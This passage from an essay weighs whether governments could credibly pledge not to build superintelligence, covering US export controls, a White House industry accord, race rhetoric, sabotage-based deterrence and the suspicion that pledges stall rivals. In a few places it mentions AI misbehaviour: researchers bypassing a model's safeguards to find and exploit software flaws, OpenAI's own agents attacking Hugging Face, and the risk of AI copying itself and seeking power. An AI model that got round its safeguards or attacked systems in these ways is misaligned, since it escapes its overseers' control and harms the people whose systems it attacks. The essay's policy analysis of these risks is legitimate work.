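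The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic then tested weaker models, including some from other companies, and found they could reproduce the results. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, told Congress that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks", according to S&P Global.

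Commerce let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement but set no criteria for doing so and provided no hearing or appeal.

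After this episode, an American president could hardly claim that Washington has no means of stopping a private model. But the order restricted who could use the two models, so Anthropic's American staff could have kept running them and started training a successor. A superintelligence pledge has to prevent a system from being built, and an export rule does not stop a company from training one in the United States.

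The order also worked because Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled and chose to comply even though it disagreed. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, and nobody could have recalled a model whose weights were already free to download. A pledge would be easier to enforce through the chips and buildings that training requires.

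Washington also used informal pressure, asking OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners, and OpenAI agreed, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Altman said he didn't object to extensive safety testing but didn't like "the government picking the customers". Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by statute. It estimated that the standard applied to Fable 5 would have halted nearly every new release in the industry.

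### What a state owes for its companies

International law usually does not treat a company's conduct as the state's own. Under rules the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a private act counts as the state's if, for example, the state instructed, directed or controlled it. Courts have applied the control test strictly. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but it did not hold the United States responsible for the rebels' abuses, because the United States lacked effective control of those operations. By the same test, a government could give a laboratory land, chips and contracts without legally counting as the builder of what the laboratory made.

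States must prevent some of the harm that private companies cause in neighbouring countries. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, which had damaged land in Washington State. The tribunal required clear and convincing evidence of serious injury. A claim of that kind would be useless once a system had escaped control.

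In other fields, governments have closed the gap between their pledges and their companies' conduct by accepting responsibility in advance. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, states are responsible for private activities in space and must authorise and continually supervise them. An American rocket company therefore needs a federal licence to launch.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a closer model for a pledge. Article IV obliges each party to "prohibit and prevent" the development, production and possession of biological weapons on its territory or anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. Each party must therefore prevent this work in private laboratories as well as its own.

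The convention also shows how long this can take. It entered into force in 1975, but the United States had no specific criminal law to implement it until 1990. Even under that law, when an Ohio microbiologist, Larry Wayne Harris, bought plague bacteria by mail in 1995, prosecutors charged him with fraud over the order because possessing the bacteria was not in itself a crime. Congress made unjustified possession an offence in 2001.

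A superintelligence pledge that copied Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention would need a deadline for passing the national law, since a 15-year delay would be far too long. It would also have to cover what a state's companies do in data centres abroad. The American biological weapons law already applies to offences by US nationals anywhere in the world. Lawmakers would find it harder to define what is banned, because the convention can permit small amounts of a pathogen for vaccine research, and superintelligence has no equivalent of a small amount.

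### The White House Accord

President Trump has signed only one of the companies' promises, the accord of 29 September 2026. Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists the other signatories as the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft and Safe Superintelligence are not on the list.

Each company agreed to four layers of controls, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes. It will:

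- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
- empower an internal team to check that those controls work;
- hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- designate an independent committee of its board to oversee the results.

Listed companies check their accounts in much the same way, but financial auditors work to published standards, and executives who certify false accounts can go to prison. The accord has no common auditor or testing method and no penalties. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord imposed no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding".

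Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, called the accord "deeply unimpressive" because it lets companies define safety for themselves, Nautilus reported. Luiza Jarovsky, who works on AI governance, objected that "alignment" and "robust internal controls" have no definition or measure. The psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out that the accord does not mention pacing, which Amodei, Altman and Musk had all endorsed about two weeks earlier. Zuckerberg defended the accord as "a significant positive step" because every major American laboratory had accepted several layers of audits. The audits improve checking, but the companies did not agree to refrain from building anything.

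### Alexandr Wang's essay

On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's superintelligence laboratory, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" in response to a reported proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, by a mathematician working with Claude. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him as finding it hard to imagine that people could control "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", or a system 1,000 times more capable than they are. He criticised his industry for assuming that superintelligence is inevitable and that only its safety remains to be solved.

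Wang's remedy is less clear. He asked the whole industry to take "meaningfully different actions from the 'default path'" but did not say whether Meta was on that path, as The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* noted. The next day he pointed to the accord, Meta's delay of its Muse model and Zuckerberg's call for laboratories to devote the "vast majority" of their computing to serving customers instead of recursive self-improvement, according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026).

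An auditor could measure compliance with that last proposal, which is an advantage. But it limits only the share of computing used for self-improvement, and total computing keeps growing. If a company used 10% of its computing for self-improvement and its total computing doubled every year, it would be using eight times as much for self-improvement after three years.

### OpenAI's two principles

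Altman and Brockman went further eight days later, when they proposed two limits for all developers. One would cap how far superintelligence may exceed people, and the cap would rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. The other would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, measured partly by perplexity.

Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI did not say where the initial limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI accepts that applying the standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment". Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*.

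If "human capabilities" include what people can do with AI's help, each better model would raise the cap for the next one. The sentence about preferring "never" to build superintelligence is similarly weak, because OpenAI itself would decide whether a system surrendered human control.

Amodei welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI's proposal gives governments no specific role, but in his own essay, published a few hours earlier, Amodei calls for a law under which public agencies or licensed third parties would test models and could block their training or deployment. Developers would also wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor.

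### Whether these promises help a state to pledge

Companies that ask for shared limits are admitting that they can't impose them alone. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its best models in September "at a real competitive cost", and that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. A government could require the same reports from every company on its territory and apply one limit to all of them. Companies that have publicly asked for shared limits would resist this less.

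American competition law gives companies another reason to want government involvement. Rivals who agree to hold back their products risk an antitrust case, and good intentions may not protect them. In 1978 an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected that defence. Courts allow many industry safety standards, so an agreed limit on capabilities might be legal, but a statute would remove the doubt. According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman argued in September that companies need not wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to start earning public confidence, and he saw international coordination as the clearest case for government help.

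Voluntary promises have sometimes led to binding rules. In July 2023 seven companies promised the Biden administration that they would have their models tested for dangerous abilities before release. Those promises made it easier to write an executive order three months later that required developers of the largest models to report their training runs and test results to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

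So far, the accord has worked more like a substitute for binding limits. Trump signed it six days after Sanders introduced his bill. As he did so, he rejected calls for a slowdown and said he was seeing substantial self-regulation by the industry. A senator who wants binding limits now has to explain why the accord is not enough. Marcus summed up its message as "We agree not to be regulated". According to the text, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but this would make audits compulsory, and companies that passed them could still build superintelligence.

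Legislators could test how serious the companies are by putting OpenAI's "never" sentence into a bill and naming an outside body to decide whether a system would surrender human control. Amodei has already asked for a law that lets outsiders block training. Altman and Brockman say society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed people, but they have not said whether that decision should bind OpenAI.

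## Race language in national AI strategies

Altman and Amodei want limits that would bind every developer, and only governments can impose them. The United States has more leading developers under its jurisdiction than any other country, and since early 2025 its government has described AI as a race it must win.

### What governments want to win

Three of Trump's senior officials introduced the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) by declaring that the country "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and compared this race with the space race. Trump has kept to this theme in later orders. In November 2025 the White House likened the Genesis Mission, its programme for applying AI to science, to the Manhattan Project. A month later Trump wrote of "a race with adversaries for supremacy" in Executive Order 14365 (Federal Register, 2025). He also named "global AI dominance"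 as a goal in his June 2026 order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), though that order mostly concerns cyber defence.

America's AI Action Plan is unclear about what winning the race would mean. It says that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. It calls for other countries to use American chips, models and software, which the United States could achieve without building superintelligence. But it also says that America must have "the most powerful AI systems in the world", which is a contest over capability. A pledge not to build superintelligence would not affect the first aim, and would conflict with the second only when the most powerful system was close to becoming superintelligent.

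*A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, issued by China's State Council in 2017, set out to build a "first-mover advantage". *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) highlights the goal of making China the "world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, and notes that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily long before the government set any targets. The council's "AI Plus" guidelines of August 2025 focus mainly on adoption, calling for more than 70% of the population to use AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

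Smaller AI powers want to be among the leaders. Matt Clifford, the investor who wrote Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025, wanted the country to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker". Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said in Paris a month later that the AI race was "far from being over", and in April the Commission published its AI Continent Action Plan. The United Arab Emirates aims to become a "world leader in AI" in its strategy for 2031. These goals allow for several leaders, unlike the "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance that Trump demanded in the American plan.

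### General AI and human control in the strategies

The Action Plan mentions neither superintelligence nor artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks). But since Trump renamed AI, the American government has appeared to be racing for superintelligence. The home page of the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* carries the slogan "America is in a race for Super Intelligence. We intend to win it." Below the slogan, the White House repeats the Action Plan's sentence about the largest ecosystem but replaces "AI" with "SI".

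Readers abroad could easily miss that "SI" still means ordinary AI in American law. In *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026), the Turkish broadcaster News explained Trump's "SI" as "superintelligence" and quoted him as "proud to be the world leader" in it. A reader who takes these words at face value would conclude that Washington has announced a race to build what a pledge would renounce.

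Other governments mention general AI more directly but give it less space. In its 2025 plan, the European Commission expects the next frontier models to bring a leap towards artificial general intelligence, and wants Europe to build computing centres large enough to train them. In April 2023 China's Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group, called for attention to developing general AI and to preventing its risks. None of the eight objectives in the Emirati strategy is general AI.

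America's AI Action Plan, published in 2025, says that the inner workings of frontier systems "are poorly understood", which can make the systems hard to predict and therefore hard to use in defence. It proposes a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, so that the armed forces can use AI more.

China's documents express more concern about losing control. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, states that AI should always remain under human control. A Chinese standards committee's safety framework of September 2024 lists the risk that future systems might copy themselves, seek power and compete with people for control. In Britain, Clifford recommended continued support for what is now the AI Security Institute, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. None of these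 texts commits a government to stopping AI development if methods for controlling it fall behind.

### Competing while cooperating

Bessent gave the fullest account of the American position in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the two countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". These exchanges would not require either country to slow AI development. Trump had agreed to the incident channel in September but said then he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

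On 19 November in Shenzhen, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, and he refused to allow anything that would "control or stifle" it. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* contrasts his remarks with Xi's call there the same day to keep AI under human control.

Xi sounds closer to supporting a pledge, but he was repeating the 2023 initiative almost word for word, and Chinese companies kept building more capable models in the meantime. Trump rejected international rules, which does not strictly exclude a unilateral American pledge, but he is unlikely to make one because he objects to anything that might stifle AI.

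Governments can also support both calls for human control and one side of the competition. On 15 November the United States and nine partners, not including China, signed a declaration on securing supply chains for sensitive technology, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. Three of the partners, Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, had signed the leaders' call for human control in September. They apparently saw no conflict between the two commitments.

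### How race language blocks a pledge

Calling AI a race implies that a country that holds back is losing. The space race had a finish that everyone could recognise, a person walking on the Moon. American officials have not specified what would count as winning in AI, so there is no point at which stopping would look safe. When Trump resisted guardrails in September, he did not have to argue that any particular guardrail was a bad idea, only that it might cause the United States to lose its lead.

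Race language also shapes what agencies do and fund. In Executive Order 14365, Trump told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state laws that conflict with his policy of global AI dominance. He told the Commerce Department to deny some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws, and told other agencies to consider similar conditions on their grants. If a state legislature copied Bloomington's ban on superintelligence, the task force would have good reason to sue. Trump also asked for a federal law to override state AI rules, with exceptions for child safety, data-centre infrastructure and a state's own use of AI. He left room for other exceptions but did not list bans on dangerous systems.

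A president who made such a pledge would have to rewrite several orders and redirect officials whose jobs are to remove restrictions. The Genesis Mission alone involves 15 federal agencies. Some of the work would still be useful under a pledge. The Action Plan asked intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign frontier AI projects, and a state that had made the pledge would want to know even more about them.

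Rivals can also quote race language to cast doubt on a pledge. If Washington promised restraint, a Chinese diplomat could point to the White House's home page. If Beijing did, an American senator could cite the phrase "first-mover advantage" from China's 2017 plan, whose main target is still four years away. A government can change a web page quickly, but its rivals will remember the old text, as will its own agencies and companies, which have made plans based on it.

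In the United States, a pledge would be politically difficult mainly for Republicans, who adopted the race language. Trump has told his supporters since early 2025 that the country must win, and he would have to explain why it should now give up part of the contest. He has also treated word choice as a matter of loyalty. On 8 October he posted that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" instead of "Super Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY", as the law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (2026), although he named no penalty. Democrats have more freedom to support limits. After Alexandr Wang's essay, Representative Ansari wrote that a pause and a ban "can't wait until 2027", VOA reported.

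These obstacles make a pledge harder but not impossible. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in March 1983, and in December 1987 he signed a treaty with it that abolished a whole class of nuclear missiles. His record as a hard-liner probably helped him, since few senators could accuse him of weakness, and the Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5. But the Soviet Union destroyed about twice as many missiles as the United States did, and a president who pledged alone could not show voters a similar concession.

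### The case for racing

Race language may be accurate. The Hill reported in July 2025 that outside observers generally thought the administration was not exaggerating the race or the importance of winning it. The article quoted one observer, at the investment firm Wedbush Securities, who called it "an AI arms race".

Opponents of restraint argue that somebody will build superintelligence whatever one country promises. They expect whoever builds it first to keep the lead, because the system will improve itself faster than rivals can catch up. On this view, the winner could then dictate terms to everyone else, so a careful country that held back would hand that power to a less careful one.

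A simple model shows why the second premise matters so much. Suppose a country's AI capability is C, and it starts at 1.0 in the leading country and 0.9 in its rival. If each country's capability grows in proportion to its current level, dC/dt = C, the leader will always be 11% ahead. But if AI also speeds up the research itself, growth might follow dC/dt = C², which gives

C(t) = 1 / (1/C₀ − t)

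where C₀ is the starting capability. The same small lead then grows enormously.

| Time (arbitrary units) | Leader | Rival | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 times |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.7 | 2.1 times |
| 0.99 | 100 | 8.3 | 12 times |

The equation is invented, and shortages of chips, electricity or data would eventually slow the growth. The model also assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader. The evidence from 2025 and 2026, including METR's findings at Anthropic, supports the predicted acceleration more than the widening gap, because rivals have kept up. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI previewed its own first reasoning model, and matched it on several mathematics and programming tests. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023.

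Supporters of racing can answer that the gap will widen only once AI systems do most of the research, which has not happened yet. If they are right, the past few years are a poor guide. But their argument also strengthens the case for caution, because people would have very little time to notice that they were losing control of a system that improved that quickly.

### Whether the winner could use the prize

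The most direct reply to the race argument is that a country gains nothing by reaching superintelligence first if it cannot control it. The White House has partly accepted this reasoning, as its officials have said that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence. In the Hugging Face attack, a small-scale example of the problem, OpenAI took about a week to realise that the attacking agents were its own.

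Countries can still get a great deal of economic and military value from AI systems that sometimes misbehave, as long as people can limit the damage. OpenAI went on to release GPT-6 Astra, for example, and customers use it despite its lapses. The reply is therefore strongest against the final step of the race, where a failure might be irreversible, which is the only step that a pledge on superintelligence would rule out.

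An advocate of racing could still argue that a careful country is more likely to keep control than a careless one. The strength of this argument depends on how much riskier the rival's system would be and how likely the rival is to build it. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe if it builds superintelligence and a 50% chance if its rival does. Suppose also that building first would stop the rival from building at all, an assumption that favors racing. Holding back is then less risky only if the rival has less than a 20% chance of building it. If the government thinks the rival would be just as careful as itself, holding back is never riskier by this measure.

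The calculation leaves out the harm of living under a rival that did keep control, which advocates of racing consider very serious. Including it would lower the 20% figure. Advocates of racing have to show that the rival is likely to build superintelligence and that it would be much worse at controlling or using it. American officials usually assert both, but China's published policy gives some reason to doubt that it is likely to build superintelligence.

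### What China is aiming at

The AI Plus targets set how many people should use AI, which suggests that Beijing cares more about spreading the technology through factories, hospitals and government offices than about building one overwhelmingly powerful system. A country that wants widespread use would give up less by making a pledge on superintelligence, because ordinary models can support most of that use.

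China's government policy does not show what its companies intend. Alibaba's Eddie Wu named superintelligence as his company's ultimate goal a month after the State Council published the AI Plus guidelines, and no official appears to have contradicted him publicly. Beijing's emphasis on AI adoption may also reflect a shortage of chips, since China has far less computing capacity than the United States. It might become more ambitious if it had more. Published plans would also leave out any secret government project.

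The evidence therefore undermines the claim that China has openly declared a race to superintelligence, but it doesn't show that China would stay out of one. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire general AI. Justifying that urgency requires better evidence of Chinese intentions than a plan for more AI agents in shops and offices.

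American policy is also inconsistent. The United States tightened its chip rules days before the Shenzhen summit, yet VOA reports that it allows Nvidia to sell some H200 processors, which are more powerful than the H100, to China under licence. A government convinced that computing power would determine the outcome of a decisive race would be unlikely to sell any to its rival.

### How a race account can cause the race

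Each government reads the other's strategy and adjusts its own, so a belief that the other side is racing can make itself true. Whether this happens depends on what each government most wants. Suppose a government values the four possible outcomes as follows:

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **We hold back** | 3 | 0 |
| **We build** | 2 | 1 |

A government might most want neither itself nor its rival to build superintelligence, and least want to hold back while the rival builds. In a simple model, it values these outcomes at 3 and 0, building alone at 2, and both building at 1. If it thinks the rival will hold back with probability q, holding back is worth 3q on average and building is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. It will hold back if q is greater than one half. A credible pledge by the rival could raise q past that point.

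Race language, by contrast, lowers q, since a rival that says it intends to win seems unlikely to hold back. It can also change the numbers in the table. If officials persuade themselves that winning alone is worth 4 instead of 2, building becomes the better choice whatever the rival does, even if they fully trust its pledge. The disagreement over race framing is largely about whether the true figure is closer to 2 or 4, which depends on whether the winner could control the superintelligence it built.

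The history is consistent with this account but does not prove it. DigiChina's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) records that the State Council released its plan on 20 July 2017. Two months earlier, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten China's top Go player, and many Chinese officials and scientists saw Go programs as proof that the United States was pulling ahead. In January 2025 Trump called DeepSeek's success a "wake-up call" for American industry, and six months later the White House published a plan titled "Winning the Race". Governments on both sides also had ordinary economic reasons to invest and would probably have published some kind of strategy anyway, but the rivalry most likely made those strategies more urgent.

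The Manhattan Project, which the White House cites as a model for the Genesis Mission, continued after the original reason for it had gone. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. The fear was reasonable, since the Allies could not ask Germany about its plans during the war. German officials had decided in 1942 against an industrial effort to build a bomb. Allied investigators found documents in Strasbourg in November 1944 showing that Germany was nowhere near a weapon, but work in the United States continued for other reasons. Joseph Rotblat appears to have been the only scientist who left on moral grounds. A national AI effort might likewise continue if China turned out not to be racing.

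Washington and Beijing talk to each other, which the wartime enemies could not do. Bessent said he wanted the new dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Each government could use it to ask the other directly whether it intends to build superintelligence, although no published account suggests that either has asked.

### Deterrence instead of a pledge

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, founder of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They opposed an American crash programme to build superintelligence because rivals would notice it and respond. They also doubted that countries would simply agree to stop, and proposed instead that states deter one another by threatening sabotage.

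*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper, calls the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country seemed to be trying to dominate AI, its rivals would try to disable the project. They might start with spying, move on to cyberattacks that corrupt a training run, and bomb the data centre as a last resort. Since every country would expect this response, none would think the attempt worthwhile. Each state would rely on its own ability to stop a rival in time, so it would not have to believe the rival's promises.

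The Center for AI Safety Action Fund based its advice to the White House on the paper in *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration’s AI Action Plan RFI*. Besides deterrence, the fund recommended tighter control of AI chips, stronger domestic industry, better intelligence on foreign projects, and the cyber weapons to "credibly deter rivals from high-risk AI development programs". The Action Plan includes several similar measures, such as checking where advanced chips are and collecting intelligence on foreign AI, but no threat to sabotage a dangerous project. The fund described AI as a "race to build a world-changing technology" in which the United States had to stay ahead, so its version of deterrence would let the race continue below some dangerous level.

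The proposal has three serious weaknesses:

- A state has to know which projects to attack. The fund wants to deter "destabilizing" projects, but rivals would need a much clearer line to know when they were at risk, and drawing it is as hard as defining superintelligence for a pledge. Automated AI research also looks much like other computing from outside, so a government might strike a harmless data centre or miss the dangerous one.
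- Sabotage may only buy time. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, but Iran soon replaced them. A company with backup copies of its model could resume training much faster than that.
- Governments might misread accidents as attacks. No government ordered the attack on Hugging Face. In a world where states openly threatened to sabotage each other's AI, officials investigating a similar break-in at a national laboratory would suspect a rival first, and might retaliate before they found the real cause.

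Deterrence avoids the main weakness of a lone pledge, which is that a rival can ignore it without consequence. It could also support such a pledge. A state that had publicly renounced superintelligence could threaten a foreign project without demanding more of its rival than of itself, and its pledge would show the rival which work was off limits. The United States could not claim to hold its rivals to its own standard while its government states on its website that it intends to win a race for "Super Intelligence".

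## The objection that a pledge is a way to stall rivals

A government that threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project doesn't need the rival to trust it. A government that pledges restraint does, at least if it hopes the rival will hold back too. Critics doubt that any rival would believe a pledge. Their argument, the stalling objection, runs like this:

- Words cost little, so a state can promise not to build superintelligence whether or not it means it.
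- A state that is behind gains if the leader slows down in response.
- A state that is ahead gains if everybody stops, because it keeps its lead.
- Rivals would not see secret work, so a state could pledge and carry on.
- A sensible rival should therefore discount the pledge, and may speed up.

### What the premises assume

A pledge not to build superintelligence is especially easy to make. A country that gives up a weapon it already has must scrap something, but until ordinary models come close to superintelligence, even the leading country gives up almost nothing by forgoing it. A pledge with a FLOP limit is an exception, because the limit could stop work the same day.

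The follower's gain depends on the leader slowing down more than the follower does. *America First*, a Substack essay, points out that some people who fear China would overtake a slower America also argue that Chinese developers advance by copying public American models. If they do, slower American progress would slow China as well, and a follower that talked the leader into slowing down would gain less than the objection implies.

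A leader that halts keeps its lead only if its rival stops too. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies are about seven months behind American ones. If American companies halted at some limit and Chinese companies kept up their pace, the Chinese companies would catch up in about seven months and then move ahead. So the objection that a pledge freezes the leader's advantage applies to a mutual halt, or to a slowdown combined with measures that hold the rival back, but not to a pledge that one state makes alone and keeps.

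The objection's best-supported premise is that work could continue in secret. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, contrasts missile silos, which inspectors can find, with AI training inside private data centres. It argues that a company could announce a slowdown and keep improving its models internally. Rivals sometimes detect secret work because publication stops. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. But AI companies already publish little about their best models, so a new silence would be harder to notice.

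The objection concludes that rivals should ignore the pledge and also that they should hurry, but these conclusions conflict. A rival that thinks the pledge is empty has learned nothing from it and should carry on as before, but one that believes it has a new reason to hurry, since it can now overtake a state that means to stop. A rival might also hurry if it reads the pledge as a sign of weakness. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, reported for the state-run Global Times that Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst, read American calls for restraint this way in September. Ma argued that companies struggling to keep a lead want everybody else to slow down, and anyone persuaded by this would conclude that catching up is possible.

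### The charge in the United States

The best-known target of this objection is the 2023 pause letter. Elon Musk, who signed it, had incorporated a company called X.AI in Nevada about two weeks before the letter's date. When his plans became public that April, critics accused him of trying to hold OpenAI back while he caught up. Another signatory, Emad Mostaque, ran Stability AI, which released language models four weeks after the letter's date.

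Neither man broke the letter's terms, because the signatories asked for a pause only on systems more powerful than GPT-4, which neither company could build at the time. Musk's first model, Grok, appeared in November 2023, after a six-month pause would have ended, and by his company's own tests it was weaker than GPT-4. He could have honoured the pause without changing his plans, while OpenAI would have had to stop. The charge of stalling rivals doesn't apply to signatories such as Bengio and Russell, who had no competing laboratory, so their signatures are better evidence of sincerity than Musk's.

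By 2026 critics were making this objection about Anthropic, a company near the front of AI development. On 4 June it published *When AI Builds Itself*, which argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. Researchers at Fudan University noted that Anthropic had filed confidentially for a share sale three days before publication and released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 five days after. They also collected criticism from the United States. Sacks, the former White House adviser, accused the company of using fear to win rules that would suppress cheaper open-source competitors. Holger Mueller of the research firm Constellation Research asked whether Anthropic wanted to freeze the market to protect its position, or to slow competitors and make room for itself. Altman had already called its approach "fear-based marketing".

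The timing is weak evidence, since a company of that size is nearly always raising money or releasing something. The researchers also describe the report as a call to pause, while the sentence they quote from it supports only having the "option" to do so. But Anthropic made its participation depend on other well-resourced laboratories joining under verification. A company that wanted credit for restraint without slowing down might choose that condition because nobody expected it to be met soon, though a sincere company that feared being overtaken would choose it too.

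### Safety talks alongside chip controls

Chinese critics made this objection most forcefully after Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. He wanted developers to slow down and asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony".

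According to ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026), editorial writers at the Global Times accused Amodei of wanting first to strangle Chinese development, to widen the gap, and only then to negotiate a slowdown with Beijing. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, writers at China Daily, another state newspaper, saw a "coordinated play" by Amodei, Altman and Musk to blunt China's advance, win favourable policy at home and keep investors enthusiastic. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, objected that Amodei admits pacing would need China's cooperation while advocating restrictions to slow China down, Asianet Newsable's *China slams Anthropic CEO's call to slow AI as 'hostile' & 'groundless'* reports.

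State newspapers would probably have attacked the essay whatever it contained. The reaction of Xiao Qian, at Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, is better evidence because her institute was taking part in unofficial safety talks with Americans. She said that Chinese experts wanted to manage frontier risks with the United States, and that the essay left them worried and disappointed, with less room for cooperation than they had expected. Her remarks appear in *لماذا تختلف أمريكا والصين حول مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي؟*, a Financial Times report by Olcott, Leahy and colleagues, published in Arabic. Participants in the talks told the same reporters that both sides feared losing control of AI systems.

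The critics are also right that Amodei is interested in the American lead. Anthropic has published a paper arguing that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment" and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

Beijing extends the suspicion to official talks. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). Chinese officials had watched Washington cite national security to justify blacklists and export controls. American statements have given them further reason for caution. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former US officials argued in July that the talks would give Washington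 valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Rediff reports that when Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding to CNBC in November, he also said the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

Nobody can tell from the chip controls whether an American call for restraint is sincere, because a government that feared an uncontrollable Chinese superintelligence would keep them, and so would one that only wanted to win. Washington introduced the controls in October 2022, before the pause letter. Their supporters argue that lifting them before a deal would make it easier for China to race and give it less reason to agree.

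But China also complains that even a sincere slowdown, combined with chip controls, would leave it behind, perhaps for good. Kendra Schaefer, head of technology research at the consultancy Trivium China, thinks Beijing does take AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* reports that an official Chinese standards body released a framework warning of "recursive self-improvement", the danger at the centre of Amodei's essay, on the same Monday that China Daily published its editorial.

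American politicians make the opposite accusation. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China. Both accusations can be right, because they concern different proposals. A slowdown by American companies alone would help China, while one combined with tighter chip controls might well help the United States. A government that wants others to believe its pledge has to make clear which kind of slowdown it is offering.

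### How a promise becomes credible

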